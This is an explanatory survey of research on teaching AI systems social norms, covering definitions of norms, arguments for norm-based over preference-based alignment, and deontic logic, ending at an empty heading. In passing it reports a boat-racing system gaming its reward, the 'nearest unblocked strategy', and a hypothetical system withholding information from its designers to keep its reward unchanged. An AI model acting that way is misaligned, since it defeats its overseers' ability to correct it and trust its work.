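# Teaching AI Systems Social Norms

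## What a social norm is

Social norms are the mostly unwritten rules that members of a community use to judge what is appropriate in a given situation. Examples include waiting your turn at a counter and keeping quiet in a library. Teaching AI systems social norms means building robots and software assistants that follow such rules around people. Researchers have tried writing norms into machines as explicit rules, training machines on human text and feedback until their behavior fits the norms, and designing machines that infer a community's rules by observing its members. The work draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, and researchers disagree about much of it, including what a norm is.

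A cleaning robot's owner asks it to tidy an office, and it sweeps everything lying about into a rubbish bag, including sweet wrappers, paper cups and somebody's phone. The robot has done its task but has still behaved wrongly. Its instructions didn't include the rule it broke, because nobody would think of telling a human cleaner not to throw away a phone. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses a version of this case, which comes from a 2016 paper on AI safety.

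### A working definition

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines norms with machines in mind. In its definition, a norm is an instruction to perform or not perform an action in some context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and enough of them demand this of one another.

"Action" here includes visible movements, mental acts, failures to act and bringing about a result. The context is the features of a situation that determine which norms apply, such as the room, the time of day, the kind of event, and who is present and in what role. Malle and colleagues asked people to state the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they collected applied to only one scene. That figure probably overstates how specific norms are to a scene, because people shown a picture of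 a library will mention silence but not rules that apply everywhere, such as not hitting others. Still, it suggests that a short list of general rules would leave out many of the norms people have in mind.

The two conditions in the definition are called prevalence and normative demand. Prevalence is the share of the community that follows the norm. Normative demand is how strongly members require it of one another. English terms for this range from "suggested" to "required" for things one should do, and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for things one should not. In preliminary research by Malle and colleagues, people largely agreed on how to order these terms by strength. Their evidence on prevalence is weaker. For the eight norms that people stated most often for each scene, the researchers report rates from 94% down to 21%, but these seem to be rates of agreement among the people asked,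 who could agree that a norm exists without following it.

Prevalence and demand usually rise and fall together, since people tend to do what others insist on, but they can also diverge. When a norm is declining, people sometimes keep demanding it after many have stopped complying. Nearly everyone may comply with a norm that nobody presses very hard if complying benefits them. A machine that recorded only prevalence or only demand would misjudge both cases.

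Malle and colleagues also distinguish having a norm in mind from acting on it. An agent represents a norm if it knows that the community follows an instruction and demands that people follow it. The agent complies with the norm if it also tries to follow the instruction for that reason. A delivery robot might stop behind a line of customers only because its collision sensor halts it, and would jump the queue if it had a gap to steer through. This robot has behaved correctly but has not complied with a norm in this sense.

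### Expectations and sanctions

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) counts a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and would prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people expect them to follow it. Some people need only these two beliefs to conform, while others conform only if they also believe that a sanction may follow. A sanction is any response that shows approval or disapproval of conduct, from a frown to exclusion.

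Bicchieri is concerned with situations where individual and group interests conflict, and she uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm affects them. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who care only about these payoffs both defect and get 1 each.

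Now suppose there is a norm of cooperation and both players have the expectations that go with it. A norm follower now ranks the outcomes, from best to worst: both cooperate, both defect, I defect alone, I cooperate alone. Cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation, while defection remains the best reply to defection. The game therefore has two stable outcomes instead of one, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. A norm follower who meets defectors may well go back to defecting.

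A norm can therefore exist while hardly anyone is seen to follow it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom Turnbull described in 1972. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing the catch. This secrecy would make no sense unless the norms of sharing and returning favours were still in force.

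Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, across a large population of people who mostly do not know one another. "Conventional" means that people keep the pattern going because of precedent. For example, they disapprove of litter in parks largely because others do. The sanction need not reach its target. If customers grumble about a queue-jumper who left the shop ten minutes ago, everyone who hears them learns that people disapprove of queue-jumping.

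### When nobody has had to enforce it

Imagine a village where everyone returns borrowed tools and nobody can remember a time when someone did not. Is returning tools a norm there?

Malle and colleagues deliberately leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm, because a community might never have needed any to keep a norm going. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri likewise allows that social norms "may not be enforced at all". In the later *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), she includes the possibility of a sanction in her definition of normative expectations, and grants that norms may not exist without sanctions of some sort. But she counts guilt as an internal sanction, so villagers who would feel bad about keeping a neighbour's saw still have a norm.

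Under Leibo and colleagues' definition, a norm requires sanctioning. They define sanctions broadly enough that a word of thanks, or gossip about the careless people across the river, might make the village's practice a norm. If the villagers have never expressed any view on the matter, they have a good practice but not a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* takes a middle position. It defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and says that social sanctions typically maintain the resulting behaviour.

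Most of this disagreement goes away if "demand" means a readiness to object rather than a history of objections. The first villager to keep a saw would presumably discover that the norm already existed. On that reading, Malle and colleagues have the better concept, but Leibo and colleagues offer a better guide to the evidence, because an outsider, human or machine, can observe objections but not the readiness to object.

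The accounts differ on two further cases, the Ik and household rules. The Ik fit Bicchieri's definition easily, since it requires only people who would conform if their expectations were met. They fit less well with Malle and colleagues' condition that enough people actually follow the norm. For household rules, *A theory of appropriateness* gives the example of one author's childhood family, which made everyone wash their hands on coming home. Leibo and colleagues don't call this a norm, because it binds only a few people who know each other well, although they agree that it helps to settle what is appropriate in that house. Bicchieri allows a norm's population to be only a few people, and Malle and colleagues set no minimum size for a community. The accounts differ here largely over labels, and a household robot would need to learn the hand-washing rule whatever it is called.

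### Milk in coffee, and other things that are not norms

Plenty of coffee drinkers take milk, but hardly any of them insist that others do the same, so Malle and colleagues class taking milk as a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because customers do expect that of each other. The two behaviors differ in normative demand, which nobody could infer from how many people do each, since both could be equally common.

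A habit is not a social norm either, because people would keep it whatever others did. Bicchieri points out that people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would go on wearing them if all their neighbours stopped. Fashions do depend on what others do. Most women would not have taken up the miniskirt in the 1960s without a sense that it was in fashion, but a woman who stuck to long skirts had no punishment to fear. Clothing choices can be a matter of fashion in one group and a social norm in another. Office staff may ignore a "dress-down Friday", while a Los Angeles gang may punish a member for wearing the wrong clothes.

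A norm is an instruction about a particular action in a particular context, while values such as fairness and dignity apply to many actions and contexts. Two communities may both value respect for the elderly but have different rules about who speaks first at dinner.

Conventions are harder to distinguish from norms. Saying "hello" when picking up the phone is a convention, because some word has to signal that the line is open and any other would work as well if everyone used it. Bicchieri distinguishes the two by conflict of interest. People who share a convention all want to coordinate, and a lone deviant mostly harms himself, while a norm restrains people from doing something tempting at others' expense. Leibo and colleagues let the categories overlap, which seems unavoidable in some cases. Precedent determines which side of the road people drive on, for example, but other drivers will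 also be furious with anyone on the wrong side.

Laws differ from social norms, in Bicchieri's usage, because a state formally sets them and specifies whom they bind and what the penalty is. Leibo and colleagues count laws as one kind of norm, but their own example shows why the distinction is useful. On a certain road, the posted limit is 65 miles per hour and nearly everyone drives at 75. The drivers could simply share a preference for getting home sooner. A driver could find out by slowing to 65. If the others overtake without fuss, they have only a shared preference and a habit of breaking the law. If they honk and tailgate, they are demanding 75 of one another, and the road has a social norm that contradicts its legal one. Leibo and colleagues think both norms then give the driver reasons to act, which the driver may reasonably weigh differently on different days. A self-driving car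 would also have to weigh them, and its manufacturer would have to defend the result.

Bicchieri distinguishes moral principles from social norms by asking whether "everyone else does it" works as an excuse. It is a tolerable excuse for not paying dues to a club where nobody pays, but no excuse for killing prisoners. People follow social norms on condition that others do, but hold themselves to moral ones regardless, at least in principle. She concedes that living in a violent enough community can wear down even that commitment. Leibo and colleagues treat moral talk as a way of sanctioning. In their view, someone who calls an act immoral is claiming that the norm against it is especially important and applies very widely.

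Calling something a norm does not mean endorsing it on any of these accounts. Bicchieri's recurring example is honour killing, which meets every condition she sets. Community pressure can even sustain a norm that most members privately dislike, if each of them mistakes the others' compliance for approval. "This community requires it" is a descriptive claim about what people accept, not the prescriptive claim that it is right.

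### Norms that nobody can put into words

Leibo and colleagues note that when people are asked how close to stand to someone while talking, they give different distances, and some answer with a gesture. Yet the same people notice at once when a stranger stands too close, and they largely agree about which cases are too close. The right distance also varies between cultures. A 1982 study by Sussman and Rosenfeld found that Japanese people sat farther apart in conversation than Venezuelans, with Americans in between. Tipping is similar in that leaving nothing is plainly unacceptable in many places, but the right amount depends on the restaurant, the service and the city in ways that experienced tippers recognise but would struggle to write down.

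Leibo and colleagues call norms of this sort implicit. Explicit norms, in their usage, are those a community can state in standard wording, chiefly laws and proverbs. This distinction concerns what people can say, not how a machine stores what it has learned. "Do not jump the queue" is easy to put into words, but a machine could learn to obey it without storing that sentence, or anything like it, as a separate item.

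Malle and colleagues define a norm as a kind of instruction, and an instruction normally names its action. Norms that are hard to put into words don't fit this definition easily. "Stand at a comfortable distance" has the form of an instruction but doesn't tell a newcomer how far away to stand. Such norms also cast some doubt on collecting norms by asking people to list them, because people can list only what they can put into words.

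### Some terms from AI

Value alignment is the effort to make an AI system act according to what people value. Machine ethics is the field that tries to enable machines to act ethically. In a top-down design, people choose principles in advance and program them in, while in a bottom-up design the machine learns acceptable conduct from examples or experience. A hybrid design combines the two. Malle and colleagues recommended a hybrid in 2019 as the safest course for the foreseeable future. In their version, researchers supply a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the machine adds to it and corrects it by taking instruction, watching people and asking for advice.

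A reward function is a formula that scores a system's actions or their results. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions and shifts towards those that score well. The cleaning robot's designers could easily write a reward function for a clean room, but it is much harder to write one that also covers people's unstated expectations, such as that their belongings won't go missing. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes people's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it, so nobody has to write one by hand.

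A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from large amounts of human writing. Leibo and colleagues argue that such models have changed the cleaning robot's problem. A language model can already predict that a sweet wrapper is less likely than a phone to belong to somebody, and its user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. The failures they see in these systems are more like an actor forgetting which part to play, as when a user gets a chatbot to drop its assigned role.

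## Why align AI with norms and not only with goals or preferences

Research on value alignment has mostly looked for the right thing to maximise. A designer writes a goal as a reward function, or a system works out what its user prefers and tries to bring that about. Some researchers who want to bring in norms argue that nobody can ever specify a goal fully enough. Others argue that preferences are the wrong target even for a machine that knows them perfectly.

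### The argument from incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from a problem that economists and lawyers have studied for decades, which is how a person who hires someone to do a job can align the worker's interests with their own. The ideal tool would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. In practice, nobody can write one. Even a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

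"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that a reward function guides a machine roughly as a contract guides a worker, and that both have gaps for much the same reasons. People drafting a contract cannot anticipate everything that might happen, and neither can people designing a reward, so the reward may lead to harmful side effects. Drafting more terms costs money, as does more engineering. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify the facts, and some rewards are useless because nobody knows how to build a system that learns from them. Gaps can also be deliberate. The parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate once they know more, just as designers plan to revise a reward after watching the system run, or they may leave the gap for a third party to fill.

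Parties to a contract also leave terms out for strategic reasons, such as to hide what they know. The paper acknowledges that the analogy to AI is weaker here, because nobody bargains with a machine over its reward. Its closest equivalents are designers who withhold information from a system so that it learns better, and a future system that withholds information from its designers so that they don't change its reward.

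Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system with points. The system learned to score highly by circling the same few targets without ever finishing the race.

Designers often have a system learn its reward from human behaviour or ratings instead of writing the reward by hand. The learned reward is still incomplete, because it comes from a limited set of examples and the system has to guess about everything they don't cover.

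Economics also gives a reason not to just patch the reward as problems turn up. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for the measurable part of a job can pull effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. Designers of a self-driving car can easily reward a fast trip without crashes, but they would struggle to reward making room for other drivers, so a stronger reward for speed may produce less considerate driving. Much of the behavior that norms require is also hard to measure.

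Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learned its route when the room was empty, and now there is a vase in the way. The reward doesn't depend on what happens to the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to an implied term in her contract, supplied by law and custom, against breaking the vase. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it, lose the job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed. Implied terms protect her too, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if her employer locked her out. Both sides can predict roughly how a court or the neighbours would fill a gap, so both can risk signing an incomplete agreement.

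The worker may avoid the vase simply because she guesses her employer likes it, and in many everyday jobs that is probably all that happens. But most workers would also walk around a vase that belonged to a neighbour their employer can't stand, and would think they had to. Implied terms explain why they stop even when the employer would be happy for them to go on, which guessing at the employer's wishes does not.

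Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system with an incomplete instruction must also be able to read this outside structure. They consider loading a list of norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract, because whether it is all right to break the vase depends on too many things. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery.

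Proponents of aligning AI with norms want a machine that can predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and count that prediction against an action when choosing what to do. In people, shame and guilt provide some of this deterrence, and very young children already object when someone breaks the rules of a game they have just learned. A machine has no livelihood to lose, so its designers would have to build the penalty in.

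The claim that machines must fill gaps by reading norms is the weakest step in the argument. People fill gaps this way, but it doesn't follow that machines have to, and the paper presents the claim as a conjecture. One alternative is a general penalty for changing the environment, but the example of the trauma patients shows how that would go wrong. Another is a system that stays unsure of what people want and asks them. That would work for one vase, but less well for a robot that has to decide hundreds of times a day what it may push aside, and whoever answered its questions would be supplying the norms anyway.

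Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also argue that reading norms is a different research programme from learning preferences. A preference belongs to one person, while a pattern of sanctions emerges from a group, and they don't think it can be reduced to the members' preferences. To some extent, preferences depend on the sanctions, because what people prefer to do often already includes a guess about how others would react. Gillian Hadfield later went further in *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk. She argues that aligning AI with an individual is a habit from engineering, where people design a product for a user, and that designers should instead align AI with social processes and institutions. Her notion of an institution includes even the office conversation about whether a colleague should have left the milk out.

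### Learning what not to do

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, draws a more modest conclusion in *Value Learning*, a series of posts on whether machines can learn what people value. He suggests that people may not need what the series calls ambitious value learning, which aims to give an AI the correct utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome by how good it is. If AI systems avoid mistakes that would end further progress, people can keep improving them.

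On this view, teaching a machine means teaching it both what to do and what not to do. Ordinary AI research already makes progress on what to do. Catastrophes come from not knowing what not to do, which people teach children through norms such as not littering and not taking other people's things. Humans would stay in charge of the overall direction and use AI as a tool for pursuing it.

Someone could accept Shah's claim and reject the one from incomplete contracts, or the reverse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that reading norms is necessary for alignment. Shah thinks that following norms might be enough to avoid catastrophe, while granting that it would not align a machine with everything people value.

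Shah argues that norms would be easier to learn than values. Nobody has a good definition of values, and people don't fully know their own. But nearly everyone learns the norms of the society they grow up in, which shows that norms can be learned. Researchers can also check a machine's progress, because they already know many norms. Physical surroundings provide some of the evidence a machine could learn from. For example, a clean carpet suggests that people don't cross it in muddy shoes. Shah compares norm learning only with ambitious value learning. Other approaches, such as designing a system to accept correction, might be even easier than learning norms.

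Norms do seem easier to learn, but it is much less clear whether they would be enough, and readers of the series raised several problems. Some norms require action, such as helping an injured person in the street, so a robot that had learned only prohibitions would walk past. Doing nothing can also be wrong, as when a robot stands still in a doorway and blocks the only way out. A robot that took the rule against entering a home uninvited literally would leave someone inside a burning flat.

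Better learning might fix those cases, but it is harder to see what would stop a machine from taking a harmful route that no norm covers. One reader imagined a society with a strong norm that people may say whatever they like and should try to be interesting. Among humans this does little harm, because nobody is interesting enough to override a listener's judgement, so the society has never needed a rule against doing so. A far more capable machine could follow the same norm, break no rule, and still produce words gripping enough to override the listener's judgement.

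If designers forbid a harmful plan, a system that still scores such plans highly will pick the most similar one that the ban missed. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to expect something similar. An optimisation problem asks for the choice x that maximises a reward R(x) subject to constraints of the form g(x) ≤ 0. If the reward and the constraints are all linear and the reward has a maximum, at least one best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region, at the limits set by the constraints. A delivery robot told to hurry, to go no faster than 5 kilometres an hour and to pass no closer than half a metre from anyone will tend to pass people at 5 kilometres an hour and half a metre away.

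LaCroix and Bengio make the same point about companies. If a company could raise its profits by getting a law repealed, then its most profitable legal plan already goes right up to the limit set by that law. They acknowledge that other kinds of problem can have their best solution well within the limits, so this does not hold for AI in general. Still, it explains why small mistakes in a rule matter so much. An optimiser may end up exactly at a mistake that a person who mostly stays away from the limit may never notice.

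Shah thinks unblocked strategies are very likely if designers fix the norms in advance and never update them. If the norms keep evolving, things might be fine, provided that they change as fast as the world does. That would be hard, because powerful AI could itself speed up the invention of things that no community has a norm for yet.

Norm following is also hard to express as maximising a quantity, which matters because most training methods work by increasing a score. Norms rule out some conduct and leave the rest open. "Keep quiet in the library" doesn't settle which book to read, so there is no single best way to comply. Rewarding a robot for every norm it follows wouldn't help either, because it could then earn reward by looking for queues to stand in. The natural fix is to maximise some other reward and treat the norms as constraints. Engineers know how to do that, but the solutions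 tend to settle on the boundary of what the constraints allow.

### The case against preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise four related ideas that they call preferentist. The first is that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The third is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

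Many methods for training AI assume at least some of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict which ones they choose, and developers then train the system to score well on that model. A common assumption is that the probability of someone choosing option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they nearly always pick the best. Given enough choices, a system can estimate the person's utility function U.

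But a person's preferences may not fit any utility function U. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may prefer neither option without thinking the two are equally good. Under a single score, one option must rank higher or the two must tie, so a machine that relied on such a score could nudge the person towards one life based on a judgement they never made.

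Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the product of reasons and values, so past choices are a poor guide to new situations. A shopper who refuses a plastic bag may be worried about plastic in the sea or may already have a bag, and the two will behave differently next week. Preferences also change, sometimes because a person has adapted to oppression or become addicted. A system that aims to satisfy a person's current preferences risks changing them in ways the person would not welcome.

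Combining people's preferences creates further problems. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The developers still don't know whether those users would think it acceptable once they had considered the authors.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role. A narrow tool should meet the criteria of its task, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume that it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without trying to pick the best one. It considers the user's values as well as the immediate request, and it may refuse to harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, which raises political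 questions.

Its best evidence comes from current practice. Developers who collect human feedback usually ask whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether the rater would like to receive it. Someone bored by tax law can still tell a helpful answer about tax from an unhelpful one. So the ratings record whether answers meet a standard, and what people call preference alignment already aligns systems with the norms of a role. This is convincing about what developers ask for, but it doesn't show what raters do, and some of them surely just pick the answer they like better.

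Standards for a role are not quite social norms as Malle and colleagues define them. Perhaps few human assistants meet the ideal of a good assistant, and communities have had little time to settle what they demand of artificial ones. But neither role standards nor social norms depend on the user's wishes. For example, an assistant may understand exactly what a user wants and still refuse to help with a cruel prank.

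### What defenders of preferences can say

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a single score is enough in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are happy to trade quality against cost or comfort against time. They also concede that, in other contexts, a defender of preferences can appeal to what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder.

A person's utility function can also give weight to other people's utility or to following a norm. On this account, the box carrier avoids breaking the neighbour's vase because a great many people strongly prefer that movers don't smash things, and the theory doesn't need to treat norms separately.

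A utility function can represent what norms demand, but this is less helpful for deciding where a machine should look to learn those demands. A system that studied only individual choices would have to guess at them.

Defenders also have formal arguments. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. A trader can lead it through three swaps that leave it with what it had at the start, three pennies poorer. Arguments of this kind support a set of axioms for rational preference, and theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Defenders conclude that if advanced AI will act this way anyway, its designers need to get the utility function right.

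The formal case for utility maximisation relies on a questionable axiom called completeness, which says that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on work by Thornley and by Petersen to argue that an agent can violate this axiom without being exploited, as long as it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. The case is therefore weaker than alignment researchers have often assumed, though it still counts against circular preferences.

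In 1955, John Harsanyi published a theorem about groups. If every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's, U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have utility functions, or that anyone could compare them across people, and they add that no single planner could compute the best outcome for humanity. These objections seem fair, but norm-based approaches offer no comparably definite rule for what a system should do when the people it serves disagree.

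The better reason to keep preferences is that norms can be terrible. A machine that learned only from a community's sanctions would find that some places demand honour killing. If it also gave weight to what the victim wants, it would have a reason to refuse. Preferences are also an imperfect standard, since people who have never had much may learn to want little. But it is hard to see how anyone could criticise a norm without asking how people fare under it, and their preferences are some of the best evidence of this. So even if preferences are a poor target for a machine, they may still be needed to judge the norms it follows.

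### Alignment or appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues go further and want to drop the idea of alignment. They say it starts with one machine obeying one person's intent. Applied to a whole society, it suggests that everyone shares some deep objective and that people disagree only because they have misunderstood something.

Leibo and colleagues find the purest example in a 2004 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which he proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. In one thought experiment, religious fundamentalists are about to finish such a machine when they consider how they would feel if an atheist were building it. Both sides conclude that they should not tamper with the machine's motives. Leibo and colleagues doubt that humanity's moral disagreements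 would be resolved this way.

The paper argues that societies hold together despite real and permanent disagreement because laws, courts and manners stop most quarrels from escalating. Behavior is appropriate when these shared standards allow or require it in a particular setting and role. A comedy-writing assistant may swear and a kindergarten teaching assistant may not, and nobody has to find a deeper goal that both of them serve. Any choice about a widely shared system will leave some people unhappy, so it matters that they stay willing to live with the result. Appropriate behavior is not necessarily good. The paper mentions research showing that thankless office tasks fall disproportionately on women, and points out that people once considered the conduct that slavery required appropriate.

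This is a good criticism of looking for one hidden goal, but not of everyone who uses the word "alignment". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use it for their own proposal, in which there are many AI systems, each under norms that people have agreed for it. Gillian Hadfield uses the word too. The important disagreement is about whether people's values would converge if they thought for long enough. People who favour norms are betting that machines can behave acceptably without an answer to that question.

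Leibo and colleagues also think the older argument for worry is much weaker now, because language models already know the kind of thing the cleaning robot didn't, such as that phones have owners. In their view, these systems' failures don't look like the indifference to side effects that researchers had feared.

Instructions to language models are still incomplete contracts, because "tidy the office" still doesn't mention phones. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, a later essay with a similar outlook, accepts that there will always be a gap between what people want and what anyone can encode, and asks how to keep society stable anyway. But a language model can often fill the gap itself, using what it has learned about human expectations, so people no longer have to spell out every one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield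 said that a machine would have to fill the gap this way. Language models therefore look more like a partial success for their argument than a refutation of it, though how well the models know norms has to be measured.

But the machine also has to give this knowledge weight when it acts. A robot could accurately predict that people will be angry about the phone and still bin it, if its training rewarded clear floors strongly enough. The optimism of Leibo and colleagues rests on systems that learned by imitating people, but developers then also train language models against rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that reward models built from human ratings are unlikely to generalise beyond the contexts in which people gave those ratings. So even a model that has learned what a phone is can then be trained on an incomplete reward.

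General knowledge also doesn't cover every local norm. A model may have learned that some communities hold some vases sacred, but it would have to find out in this clinic whether the patients feel that way about this vase.

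## Writing norms as explicit rules

If a clinic wants its robot to stay away from a sacred vase, somebody could write that rule down. Much of the work on norms in machines starts this way. Researchers store each norm as a separate item in a norm base, which the robot consults when it decides what to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered a complete list of norms impossible, and people who build norm bases don't really dispute that. These builders want a starting list for one kind of robot in one kind of place, which people can then correct. Even a short list needs a format, though, and the obvious one causes problems.

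### Deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of what people ought to do, may do and must not do. It needs only one new symbol, O. If A stands for "the robot knocks", then OA means that the robot ought to knock. An action is forbidden if the robot ought not to do it, O¬A, and permitted if it is not forbidden, ¬O¬A.

Logicians modelled O ("it ought to be that") on the older logic of necessity, an analogy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* finds in Georg Henrik von Wright's work from 1951. Whatever is necessary is also true, but people often fail to do what they ought. Standard Deontic Logic, the textbook system, therefore assumes the weaker principle that nobody ought both to do a thing and not to do it (¬(OA ∧ O¬A)), which allows for people breaking norms but rules out conflicts between norms.

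### Chisholm's puzzle

Norms depend on context, so a natural way to write them is "if context C holds, then A ought to happen", or C → OA. In ordinary logic, this is false only when C is true and OA is false. Denying the rule "if there is a fire, the robot ought to lock the exits" therefore logically implies that there is a fire.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a worse problem in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives his story in four sentences, with g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

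1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: Og.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
4. Jones doesn't go: ¬g.

The story is ordinary, but its first two sentences together imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours (Ot), and the last two imply that he ought not to tell them (O¬t). Standard Deontic Logic rules out having both obligations.

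The third sentence describes a duty that applies only because Jones has failed in another duty. Robots need many norms like this. For example, a robot shouldn't drop cups, but if it drops one, it should tell somebody about the broken glass.

The second and third sentences have different forms, but giving them the same form doesn't solve the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why, using a similar story about a broken promise. If the second sentence becomes g → Ot, it follows from the mere fact that Jones isn't going. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from his duty to go. In both cases the opposite advice would also follow, so the revised sentence gives Jones no guidance.

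Giving up the assumption that obligations never conflict doesn't help much either. If Jones ought to tell them and ought not to, then in logics of this family he ought to do both at once. Doing both is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies every sentence, so Jones ought to do everything. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, call this normative explosion. A robot with one conflict in its norm base could derive an obligation to do anything, such as flood the kitchen.

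Some logicians instead treat conditional obligation as a basic relation, O(B/A), meaning that B ought to be the case wherever A is settled. In Carmo and Jones's 2002 system, someone who has decided to break a promise still ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but actually ought to apologise. One objection, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation a person should act on. Saint-Croix and Thomason argue that Chisholm's puzzle has no single solution because it contains several separate problems.

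### Norms with a strength

Malle and colleagues also replace the "if" sentence with a relation. They write a norm as D(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context, and D takes any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means the community prohibits the action in that context, 0.5 means the action is optional, and 1 means the community prescribes it. An action people merely frown upon might get 0.3.

Jones's story no longer produces a contradiction. Telling the neighbours has a value near 1 when he is going and near 0 when he is staying at home, and a machine looks up only the context it is in. But this works partly because D(A, C) only stores norms and has no rules for deriving new ones. Any system that uses the norms must also count staying at home as a violation. Otherwise Jones could stay at home, obey every norm for that context, and be judged to have done nothing wrong.

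The formula also has to represent a norm's prevalence. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to represent it as a confidence interval around D. The interval would be narrow for a norm that nearly everyone follows and wide for one that people follow inconsistently. This keeps the formula simple, but a single interval can't represent a declining norm that everyone still demands and half the community ignores.

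A later version avoids this. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) define a norm by the community, the context, the action, the strength of the demand and the prevalence. Demand and prevalence can each have their own interval. The demand scale is the earlier one stretched to run from −1 for the strongest prohibitions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions, with permissions at 0.

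### What human norms require of a machine

Malle, Bello and Scheutz derived their format from six properties of human norms. First, norms come in at least three types: prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions. A machine has to record which type applies to an action, because each type affects its plans differently. Second, norms are specific to contexts, so the machine must recognise its context, which is itself a hard problem.

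The third and fourth properties are prevalence and graded demand, and a machine has to estimate both. It can rarely tell how many people follow a norm just by watching them, so Malle and colleagues suggest that designers supply a starting value, which the robot then adjusts by observing people and asking them. To estimate demand, they would combine evidence of how consistently people comply, how forcefully they exhort or warn each other, and how harshly they react to a violation, since shouting suggests a stronger norm than a raised eyebrow does.

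Norms also conflict, and sometimes every available action breaks at least one. Some norms are more binding than others, so some violations are worse, and the machine needs a procedure to compare them.

The sixth property is that people seem to store norms in an organised way. When Malle and colleagues showed participants a picture of a library, the norms the participants listed formed a network, with a core that many mentioned and a periphery that few did. In a machine, each node of such a network would be an instruction with its demand value, and each link would give the probability that two norms apply in the same context. This is the most speculative of the six properties because, as the researchers admit, little is known about how human norm networks are organised.

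### Finding out which norms people have in mind

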